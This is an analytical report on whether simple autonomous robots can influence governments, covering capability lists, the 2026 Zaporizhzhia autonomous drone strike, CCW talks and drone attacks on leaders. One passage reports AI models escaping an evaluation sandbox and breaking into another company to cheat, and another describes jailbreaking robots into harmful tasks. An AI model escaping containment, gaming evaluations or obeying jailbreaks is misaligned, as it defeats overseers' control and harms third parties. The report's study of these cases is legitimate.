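# Can simple autonomous robots influence governments? The capabilities between small machines and political power

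## The two ends of the gap and the capabilities between them

A simple autonomous robot senses and acts within a narrow task without moment-to-moment human control, and has no model of politics or of people's plans. Robot vacuum cleaners and most small drones fit this definition. Governments have nevertheless closed airports, bought new defences and rewritten regulations because of such machines. Robotics, the study of international conflict and AI safety research all bear on how this happens and on what a robot would need to influence a government on its own initiative, but the three fields rarely use the same terms.

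*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts machines by whether they have a body and whether they can reason. A classical robot, such as a jointed arm in a car factory, has a body but lacks the autonomy and reasoning of an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more) connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Many AI agents have no body. Systems that combine a body with an agent's autonomy and reasoning are called "embodied AI", and there are still few of them.

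### Three machines

A robot vacuum cleaner has a bumper switch, infrared sensors underneath that detect the edges of stairs, counters on the wheels and, in more expensive models, a laser rangefinder or a camera. Its software uses their readings to build a floor plan, mark the strips it has already cleaned, choose the next one, and steer back to the charging dock when the battery runs low. These are decisions in a modest sense, since no person makes them. But the plan shows little more than free floor, obstacles and the dock. It records a dog and a box of documents alike as obstacles, and a person, if at all, as an obstacle that moves.

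A drone that flies to fixed coordinates senses even less. A satellite receiver gives its position, and gyroscopes and a pressure sensor give its tilt and height. Many times a second, the flight controller compares these readings with the next point on a list loaded before take-off, and corrects the course if wind has pushed the aircraft off it. The coordinates could be those of a wheat field or a parliament building, and nothing on board distinguishes the two. Some one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets, are no more sophisticated than this.

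A drone that recognises a class of object adds a camera and an image classifier, a program that its developers adjusted on many labelled pictures until its labels were mostly right. For each frame, the program returns a label, such as "lorry", and a score for how well the image fits. A human-written rule then determines whether the drone follows the object, photographs it or, if the drone is a weapon, attacks it. A weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention is an autonomous weapon. This is a large step in law and ethics but only a small one towards political influence. The classifier cannot distinguish a lorry full of ammunition from a lorry full of flour if the two look alike, and the machine has no variable that represents the government that owns the lorry or what that government will do next.

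### Effect, influence and the seven functions

A political effect is any change in what a government decides or does, whether or not anyone intended it. Robots have such effects simply by becoming more common. In 2026 China drew up a national standard system for humanoid robots and related machines. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reviews this and other official responses. Officials were reacting to the industry's growth, and no robot was trying to bring about a standard.

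Political influence is narrower, covering only political effects that an actor intended and brought about. Suppose an armed group flies drones into a refinery and announces that the attacks will end when the government frees its prisoners, and the government does so. This is influence by coercion, which means getting someone to act, or to stop acting, by threatening or inflicting harm that will end if they comply. Although the drones carried out the attacks, the influence belongs to the group, which is the drones' principal. A machine's principal is the person, group or state whose aims it serves.

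On these definitions a simple autonomous robot cannot have political influence at all, and it is as well to be plain that the definitions are doing the work. A machine with no model of politics cannot intend a political result. So the literal answer to whether such a robot can influence a government is no, and that answer is worth very little to a ministry with drones over its power stations. It is more useful to break influence into the jobs that somebody or something has to do, and to ask who did each. There are seven:

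1. Move and keep operating: reach a place, stay powered, survive weather and breakdowns.
2. Recognise objects or people.
3. Choose an act that matters politically, out of all the acts within reach, and a moment when it will matter.
4. Obtain machines, money and access.
5. Coordinate them, so that many small acts add up to one large one.
6. Persuade, or state a demand, so that someone in government learns what the actor wants.
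7. Adapt and hold on to gains when opponents respond.

Moving and recognising depend on the machine itself. An engineer can test both in an empty hangar with cardboard targets, and the results will mean much the same next year. The other capabilities can't be tested this way because they are strategic, meaning that the right move depends on what other people will do. Whether an act matters politically depends on who is in office and what they fear. People who control money and access may refuse to hand them over, a demand works only if someone believes it, and opponents change their methods because the last attack worked.

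The line is not perfectly clear. Two robot vacuum cleaners can coordinate without strategy by sharing a floor plan and splitting the rooms between them, but choosing the week of a summit for forty drones to appear is strategic. Similarly, a camera can match a face to a photograph of an official, but working out whose signature the budget needs takes more than recognition. An ability beyond moving and recognising is an intermediate capability if a machine would need it to influence a government by itself. Long-term planning and persuasion are the usual examples.

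### Who supplies what the machine lacks

Robots rarely act entirely by themselves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) points out that users, other people such as hired crowdworkers, and other AI systems can supply some of the capabilities an AI model lacks. This applies even more to robots, which lack more capabilities. A state can buy a thousand drones, someone can choose the targets and type in the coordinates, and the foreign minister can state the demand. A language model could draft the ultimatum or work out the timetable.

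*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as starting with a partly built ladder. The existing rungs are money, expertise, personnel, access and perhaps a distribution network, and AI adds some of the missing ones. In the political example, a model can write any quantity of propaganda, but the text falls well short of political influence without an audience and a place on the platforms where that audience reads.

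The target's own response can also produce the political effect. When a drone hovers beside a runway, the authorities stop the flights even though the drone has damaged nothing. If the pilot is a teenager who has lost the signal, the closure is a political effect without influence, because nobody intended it. If the pilot works for a hostile state that was counting on the closure, the drone is an instrument of influence. The machine could be identical in both cases, so inspecting it would not settle which had occurred.

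For this reason, a threat model (a step-by-step account of how a given actor could cause a given harm) has to identify who or what performs each step. Otherwise, it is easy to credit the robot with what its owner and its frightened target did.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put a related thought in symbols. They write the effective power of an AI system as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

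where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for its autonomy, r for the resources it can use, d for the authority that people have delegated to it, k for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They leave F unspecified, so nobody can compute anything with it. What is interesting is that they decline to treat the factors as a product, or to require that all of them be present. If power were a product, a zero anywhere would make the whole thing zero, and a machine with no grasp of politics would be harmless whoever owned it. The formula also contains an item that the seven functions cover only loosely, under access: delegated authority. A system that an official has empowered to issue orders may not need to persuade anyone.

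### Published lists of dangerous capabilities

AI safety researchers have made their own lists, mainly to decide what to test for in general-purpose AI models. An influential list, now a historical document, is in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper considers disasters on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order, such as a war between states. It names nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's information about itself and its circumstances) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment, earning money and running further copies of itself, or other systems).

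Political strategy is the entry closest to this report's subject. Shevlane and colleagues define it as the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, in settings with several actors and a rich social context. They suggest that a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations would be a sign of it. This is a rather weak proxy, because many people who can predict how a negotiation will end could not have changed the outcome.

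*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, is the better reference for the present. It lists seven capabilities that bear on loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Political strategy is not on the list, probably because the list is narrower in scope and explicitly non-exhaustive, not because political strategy has stopped mattering. Several ingredients of political strategy still appear under other names, above all theory of mind, the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning.

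The table below roughly matches the two lists to the seven functions. Several entries could fit in more than one row.

| Function | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Move and keep operating | Self-proliferation, for software only | Autonomous replication and adaptation, for software only |
| Recognise objects or people | No entry | No entry |
| Choose an act that matters politically | Political strategy; long-horizon planning | Theory of mind; agentic capabilities |
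| Obtain machines, money and access | Weapons acquisition; cyber-offence; AI development | No separate entry |
| Coordinate them | Self-proliferation, in part | Agentic capabilities, which include delegating tasks |
| Persuade or state a demand | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Persuasion; deception |
| Adapt and hold on to gains | Long-horizon planning; situational awareness | Oversight evasion; situational awareness |

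Neither list includes walking, flying or seeing. Both were written with models in data centres in mind, so they mostly cover capabilities that the three machines lack. A drone, for example, can fly and see but has almost none of the listed capabilities.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that researchers had seen AI systems show rudimentary forms of the listed capabilities in laboratory settings, but that the systems usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also judged that no current system could combine several of these capabilities over a long period in the real world. On software tasks, the best agents succeeded half the time when the work lasted just over two hours, and 80% of the time only when it lasted about 25 minutes.

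Some of that soon became outdated. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had found a way out of an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They then exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This went well beyond a rudimentary laboratory capability, but it had no political content.

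*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) repeats the assessment that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it adds little independent support. Even if the assessment is right, it doesn't rule out political influence, which requires much less capability. Lobbyists regularly change government decisions without escaping anyone's control. A system could fall far short of the capabilities needed for loss of control and still, with some help, change a ministry's position on one question.

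### The untidy bedroom and Moravec's paradox

A sceptic may argue that household robots do not threaten a state, because they cannot tidy a child's bedroom and threatening a state is much harder.

The factual premise was correct at the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues list household work among the tasks that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do. The best systems they describe are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", these models could carry out a sequence of steps in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but they still had trouble with unusual object shapes and unexpected events.

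The inference is the weak part of the argument because it assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, so that a machine that fails at an easy task cannot succeed at a hard one. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He explained that animals have had about a billion years to evolve seeing and moving, which therefore feel effortless, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard only because we are still bad at it. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarized the paradox as "the hard problems are easy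 and the easy problems are hard". *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, an article that quotes Pinker, also attributes part of the gap to robotics having had fewer resources than the rest of AI.

If the paradox holds, a robot's failure with socks is no evidence about a machine's capacity to plan. But the paradox does not imply that politics will be easy for machines. In a 1997 passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, Moravec described human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Politics is mostly social interaction, so his map places persuading a minister among the hardest tasks for machines, along with physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

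The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and rejects the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it looks true because of which tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are trivial. They also ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts, because they are hopeless. This leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay (2026), he concludes that the paradox expresses the values of AI technologists more than a fact.

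Narayanan thinks superhuman reasoning in open-ended fields is a myth, partly because such fields offer no quick way to check an answer. A chess program gets millions of clear verdicts on its moves, but no program can get that kind of feedback on legal arguments. Politics seems even harder, since the effects of a political move may take years to appear and be difficult to separate from those of other events. CSIS similarly observes that AI has advanced fastest in cyber operations partly because training favours skills that are easy to validate. But Narayanan also warns against taking comfort from the clumsiness of today's robots. Computer vision was a standard example of what machines could not do until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, and robotics could improve with as little warning.

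The sceptic's argument also overlooks the machine's principal, a flaw unrelated to the paradox. Tidying a room means handling hundreds of differently shaped things without breaking them and knowing where each belongs. Flying to a point in open air requires neither skill, and most disruption doesn't either. A drone that cannot handle household objects can still bring an airport to a halt if its principal chooses the target. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore true only of the machine alone, but governments have to deal with the machine and its principal together.

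### "AI has no body"

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They are replying to the related objection that a language model can do harm only on a screen, because it cannot walk into a ministry or pick up a rifle. They cite two research systems as illustrations. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions in a task environment, and Toolformer trains a model to choose when to call another program and to use the result. They acknowledge that both systems showed only particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, and that neither showed unrestricted autonomy or reliable operation of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, because the models there damaged a real company without having bodies.

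The reply is sound, but it doesn't answer the question about robots. It shows that AI software might affect a government without one, for example by sending officials persuasive emails. The two literatures would apply to the same machine only if someone gave a robot the intermediate capabilities. Developers have begun to do this by letting language models control robots, including household ones.

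Perlo and colleagues note that robots running on language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get past safety rules. Researchers have shown that an attacker can use jailbreaking to make a robot perform harmful physical tasks. The attacker doesn't need to build or own a robot, because a jailbroken household robot serves the attacker's aims instead of its owner's for as long as the prompt works.

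## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026: what a small autonomous drone decided

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. It missed and blew up against the wall of a block of flats, where people had taken shelter. The explosion fatally injured Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting. Ukrainian officers and investigators concluded that no person had chosen the drone's target. If they are right, the drone was both a simple autonomous robot and an autonomous weapon, and the case shows roughly how much such a machine decides. Four months later 128 states met in Geneva to consider rules for such weapons, which raises the question of whether the strike had a political effect.

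### What the investigators found

Almost everything public about the strike goes back to an investigation that *The New York Times* published on 24 August 2026. The fullest retelling is Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. About six drones flew together towards the petrol station, 14 km from the front line, without transmitting radio signals. They carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer inside two recovered drones. It is a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars, and it was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read its contents. These included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that specified what kinds of object the drone should attack.

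The case that the drone chose its own target rests on its code and its missing antenna together, because no single finding proves it. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route. The minicomputer is powerful enough to recognise objects, but it has many other uses. The code is better evidence, because a drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need a list of object types. A drone whose operator picks the target on a screen could carry similar code, but the missing antenna makes an operator unlikely here.

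Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the minicomputer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the hardware was its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Outsiders have to rely on Ukraine, a party to the war, for the contents of the memory and for the claim that the fatal drone worked in the same way. That claim is plausible, since Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, but no independent source has confirmed it.

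### What people decided and what the software decided

According to the reported findings, people made most of the decisions. Developers chose which types of object the software would look for. Operators chose the city, the petrol station and the time of launch, and sent several drones at once. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute quoted in Rzeczpospolita, called the weapon a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

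The software kept the drone on course and, near the petrol station, picked an object in the camera's view that matched a type it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank. The software therefore chose which object to attack and when. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could call it off.

The accounts differ on how much this left to the software. The Insider reports that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, while Hindustan Times describes them as sending it to an area without designating a target. The difference matters because "target" could mean the petrol station, in which case a person selected it and the software selected only the point of impact, or a tank, which the software selected. The second meaning is somewhat closer to how lawyers and armies use the word, but even then the software was choosing among the few objects on and around one forecourt.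 Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". That is true of the last seconds of the flight, but people decided to attack a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

### How a recogniser matches a category

The drone's recogniser is an image classifier, in essence a very long formula containing a great many numbers. Training changes the numbers slightly whenever the answer is wrong, until the formula responds to visual patterns that pictures of the same type share, such as the rounded ends of a tank. The developers then fix the numbers and load the formula onto the drone. For any frame from the camera, it computes

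s = f(x; θ)

where x is the frame, as a grid of brightness and colour values, θ is the fixed set of numbers from training, and s is a list of scores, one for each type of object. If the score for "propane tank" is high enough, the drone treats that part of the picture as a target.

During the flight only x changes, so the score depends just on how the fuel tank looks. The tank's political importance depends on facts such as who relies on the fuel and how the public would react to an explosion. These facts can affect the strike only through the people who choose the types of object and the place. A weapon could be trained to recognise a national flag, and it would then pick out politically loaded objects, but it would process the flag as a pattern of colours and edges, as it does a tank.

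The law of war raises a similar difficulty. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A recogniser trained only on tanks returns no score for people sheltering beside a wall. Developers could add "person" as a type, but the recogniser still could not determine from that label whether someone is a combatant or whether the expected harm is proportionate.

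According to The Insider, the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get round a building near the petrol station. It may well have identified a tank correctly but been unable to reach it, in which case the fatal error was not one of recognition.

### Last-mile autonomy and the definitions

Both armies already routinely use machine vision in a more limited way, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and marks a target on the drone's video, and the software then steers the drone through the final seconds of the attack, which it can do even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology.

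In last-mile autonomy, by contrast, a person has seen the particular object before the drone attacks it. Heavy jamming gives both armies a reason to drop this step. Jamming cannot cut the link to an operator if the drone doesn't need one, and such a drone does not reveal where its operator is. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the country is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

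The main definitions of an autonomous weapon turn on the same difference:

- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines it as a weapon that selects and applies force to a target without human intervention. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.
- Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is nearly the same, as Hindustan Times notes. It applies to any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after an operator has switched it on. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.
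- The UN's expert group on the subject had a provisional text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

None of these definitions mentions intelligence or a particular shape, and Anews notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Drones with last-mile autonomy don't meet any of the definitions as long as the operator actually chooses the target. If the reports are accurate, the Zaporizhzhia drone does meet them, though it is a marginal case under the ICRC's definition because its users knew the location to within a few dozen metres.

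Such weapons are hard to regulate because the two kinds can look identical. Hindustan Times points out that they may have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. Inspectors would need the kind of evidence Ukraine found in the minicomputer's memory. They would probably get it only from wreckage after an attack, and not even then if the army had encrypted the memory.

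### First of what?

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. The claim is narrow, since it covers only Russian drones, civilian deaths and documented cases. In Rzeczpospolita's version, Bondar says the case would be the first if the findings are confirmed.

The claim became broader as it spread. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths, including those of soldiers, that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*, from the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, calls the strike the first confirmed case of an attack drone controlled by a fully autonomous AI system. That is hard to defend, because Ukrainian intelligence had already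 described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses the same minicomputer to select targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

A possible earlier case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made drones had attacked retreating fighters there in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. Analysts have disputed the case ever since, because the panel did not establish that the drones were choosing their own targets at the time, or that they killed anyone. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better on both points, because the deaths are certain and the evidence of autonomy includes code from recovered drones. Bondar's narrow claim is probably correct, but a soldier may well have died the same way earlier without anyone examining the wreckage.

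### The Geneva review conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade when its Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

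Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that in September the Geneva group Lex International had also named India as a key opponent of negotiations, with Brazil, Ireland and Norway leading the effort to start them.

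*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International and is openly disappointed with the result, so his judgements should be treated with some caution, but he follows the successive drafts closely. The majority first proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were dropped. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

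The mandate runs for two years. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts will develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol. Some coverage overstated what was agreed. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes an agreement to open formal negotiations, but "negotiate" was one of the words Russia had refused.

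Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere. Both views have some merit. The previous mandate required experts to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), and the new one requires the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can still veto its contents and its legal force, and neither has shown any sign of wanting binding rules.

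### Did the strike change anything in Geneva?

The timing makes it unlikely that the strike had a large effect. Under the previous mandate, the experts' report was already due at the end of 2026, so the conference would have taken up the question without any strike. Most of the support was also in place. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The public learned of the drone's apparent autonomy only on 24 August, 11 days before the experts adopted their report on 4 September.

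Support seemed to grow afterwards. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote on 7 September that a record number of states now favoured negotiations on binding rules, and it mentioned growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The August count covered states ready to negotiate from a particular text, while the November count, around 100, covered states that supported binding rules, so the difference between them doesn't show how many states changed their position.

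Votes at the UN General Assembly are also little help in judging whether the strike influenced governments. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. Stop Killer Robots gives 156 for the 2025 resolution, so support rose after the strike. However, the first such resolution had already attracted 164 states in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

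A government that changed its position after 24 August and cited the strike as a reason would show that the strike had an effect. Neither Cyprus Mail nor Løvold mentions Zaporizhzhia in explaining the result. The ICRC said that concern had sharpened during 2026, but in the statement ABC Color quotes, it attributes this to AI systems that had shown they could act beyond the control of their developers and users. The strike may have given campaigners a vivid example, but there is no good evidence that it changed the mandate. The states that weakened the text held the same position before and after the strike.

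Even if the strike had led to more votes for a treaty, that political effect would not have counted as influence, because Russia, the drone's principal, was trying to prevent binding rules.

### Who performed the seven functions

| Function | Performed by | In the Zaporizhzhia strike |
|---|---|---|
| Move and keep operating | Machine, after a human launch | It flew without a pilot, but failed to get round a building |
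| Recognise objects or people | Machine | It matched a type of object that developers had chosen |
| Choose an act that matters politically | People | Operators chose a petrol station in a city near the front |
| Obtain machines, money and access | People | Russia acquired minicomputers that Nvidia says it does not sell there |
| Coordinate them | People | Operators sent about six drones together, and launched attacks in waves |
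| Persuade or state a demand | Nobody, in this strike | No account reports a demand tied to it |
| Adapt and hold on to gains | People | Developers test and revise the software between attacks |

None of the six drones was transmitting, so they could not coordinate by radio to divide up targets or report a miss. They flew together like a swarm, but operators could produce the same formation by giving each drone the same destination and launching them close together.

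## Drone attacks on political leaders, from Caracas to Antwerp

Some attackers have aimed drones at government leaders. Drones exploded near Venezuela's president in 2018 and at the home of Iraq's prime minister in 2021, and both men survived. Belgian prosecutors suspect two men of preparing a similar attack in Antwerp in 2025. In 2020 a remotely operated gun killed an Iranian nuclear scientist, the only target hit in these four cases. Even a successful killing may not change what a government does, and a statistical study of 298 assassination attempts gives some idea of the effect.

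### What happened in Caracas

On 4 August 2018 Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, was speaking at a military parade in Caracas when two explosions interrupted him. Bodyguards ran on to the stage to shield him, and state television showed the soldiers scattering. The government said attackers had tried to kill him with two drones carrying explosives, but firefighters said a gas canister had blown up in a nearby flat. At first the available pictures showed a burning flat and no drone, which seemed to support the firefighters' account.

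*Did Drones Attack Maduro in Caracas?*, by Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public videos, pictures and posts, examined footage that appeared the next day. One clip showed a drone exploding in mid-air. The investigators matched street lights, a building and a fence in the clip to the western end of the avenue where the parade took place, and matched its soundtrack to recordings of the speech. A second clip showed another drone losing control and falling. They traced it to the building with the burning flat, 400 metres from the stage, where the wall had a hole near where the drone came down. This drone very likely exploded after it crashed, about 14 seconds after the first drone exploded. The firefighters had correctly reported a fire but were probably wrong about its cause.

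Bellingcat could not establish why the attack failed. Néstor Reverol, the interior minister, credited the government's electronic countermeasures, but the available footage neither confirmed nor refuted his claim. An anti-government social media account called Soldados de Franelas ("T-shirt Soldiers") said snipers had shot the drones down, but the footage did not support this.

The investigators also could not say who was responsible. The account posted "Time's up" 27 minutes after the attack and later "we demonstrated that they are vulnerable", but it never clearly claimed responsibility. In 2019 a man who would not give his name told CNN that he had helped to organise the attack, but outsiders have little means of checking his claim.

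Reverol also said that the attackers had controlled the drones from nearby streets. If so, people flew them throughout, and the drones were not autonomous. The case is still relevant because autonomy would have replaced only the pilots and would not have changed the political questions.

### The claim that Maduro staged it

Some observers suspected the government of staging the attack to justify a purge of disloyal officials and journalists (WOLA, 2018). David Smilde of WOLA, a Washington research and advocacy organisation on Latin America, thought the attack was too amateurish to have been staged. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a government that wanted to blame amateurs might well stage a clumsy attack.

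The broadcast is better evidence against staging. Maduro had cultivated an image of command, backed by a united army, and Bellingcat judged that he had never looked so vulnerable in public. A government staging an attack would probably not have shown its soldiers running away on live television. Maduro later made use of the attack, but this is weak evidence of staging because he could exploit a real attack just as easily as a false one. Staging is unlikely, although nobody has ruled it out.

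Bruno Oliveira Martins and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argued that whether the attack was genuine matters less than one might expect. Either small drones can threaten a president, or some political actor thinks the public will believe they can. In both cases, the idea gains credibility and people begin to respond to it. The two researchers suggested that the incident might add urgency to the regulation of low-level airspace in Latin America. Such rules would be a political effect of the attack, though presumably an unintended one.

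### Who gained from the attack

Within days the government had arrested at least six people and raided two hotels. Reverol said that one of the suspects had taken part in an assault on a military fort the year before, so the authorities had probably been looking for some of these people already. On 7 August intelligence officers arrested Juan Requesens, an opposition member of the National Assembly, and the government accused Julio Borges, an exiled former president of the Assembly, of helping to plan the attack. In October the authorities detained Fernando Albán, an opposition councillor, over the case, and he died after a fall from the intelligence service's headquarters. In August 2022 a court convicted 17 people, sentencing Requesens to eight years in prison and others to up to 30.

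If the attackers wanted to embarrass Maduro, they briefly succeeded, but if they wanted him dead or out of office, they failed. He stayed in power for over seven more years, until American forces captured him in January 2026. The attack also gave his government a more persuasive justification than most for jailing opponents. It had jailed opponents before 2018 too, so some of the arrests might have happened without the drones, but on balance the outcome served Maduro. The arrests were a political effect, but the attackers cannot have intended them, so under this report's definitions the attackers had no political influence.

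### Baghdad, November 2021

Early on 7 November 2021, a drone carrying explosives struck the Baghdad residence of Mustafa al-Kadhimi, Iraq's prime minister. Iraqi officials said the attackers had sent three drones and guards had brought down two. Kadhimi escaped serious injury, but the explosion wounded several of his guards. Four weeks earlier, parties close to Iran had lost many of their seats in a parliamentary election, and were disputing the result. Two days before the attack, a protest by their supporters had turned into a deadly clash with security forces. Suspicion fell on militias aligned with Iran, but no group claimed responsibility.

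If the attack was meant to overturn the election, it failed, because Iraq's supreme court confirmed the result in December. Kadhimi lost office in October 2022 to Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, the candidate of an alliance that included the parties close to Iran. The alliance got its chance in June 2022, when the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, whose movement had won the most seats, told his 73 members of parliament to resign. Most of their seats went to his rivals. Fear of another attack may have affected the bargaining, but the resignations and the transfer of seats are enough to explain the change of prime minister.

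### The alleged Antwerp plot

On 9 October 2025 Belgian police searched four homes in Antwerp and arrested three young men. Federal prosecutor Ann Fransen said there were signs that the suspects intended a jihadist-inspired attack on politicians and wanted to build a drone for it, according to the Portuguese newspaper Observador (2025). Prosecutors did not name a target, but the foreign and defence ministers confirmed that it was the prime minister, Bart De Wever, The Brussels Times' *Terrorist assassination plot against Belgian PM foiled* reports.

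The authorities released one of the three for lack of evidence. The other two, aged 18 and 23, face charges of taking part in a terrorist group's activities, preparing a terrorist offence and attempted terrorist murder, according to The Brussels Times' *Terror suspects who planned attack on Belgian PM will remain in prison*. That headline states the plan as a fact, but the only reported court decisions concern whether to hold the men before trial. The Brussels Times' *foiled terror attack on politicians was technically impossible say suspects lawyers* reports their lawyers' argument to the appeal court that the attack was "technically impossible", in part because the 3D printer police had found could not produce a drone or a weapon. The latest reported decision, covered in The Brussels Times' *Court extends detention of suspects of terrorist plan with a drone*, keeps them in custody for another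 month. No verdict seems to have followed, so the plot remains an allegation.

Belga News Agency's *Up to six years prison for foiled attack on PM De Wever* is about a plot from March 2023, when De Wever was mayor of Antwerp, that is separate from the drone case. The appeal judges convicted five people of preparing a terrorist attack but acquitted them of attempted terrorist murder. According to BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, the judges thought the plans had remained vague and saw no sign that the group would have carried them out. They cut the leader's sentence from 13 years to six. The drone suspects face similar charges over a machine they had allegedly not yet built, so the more serious charge could be hard to prove for the same reason.

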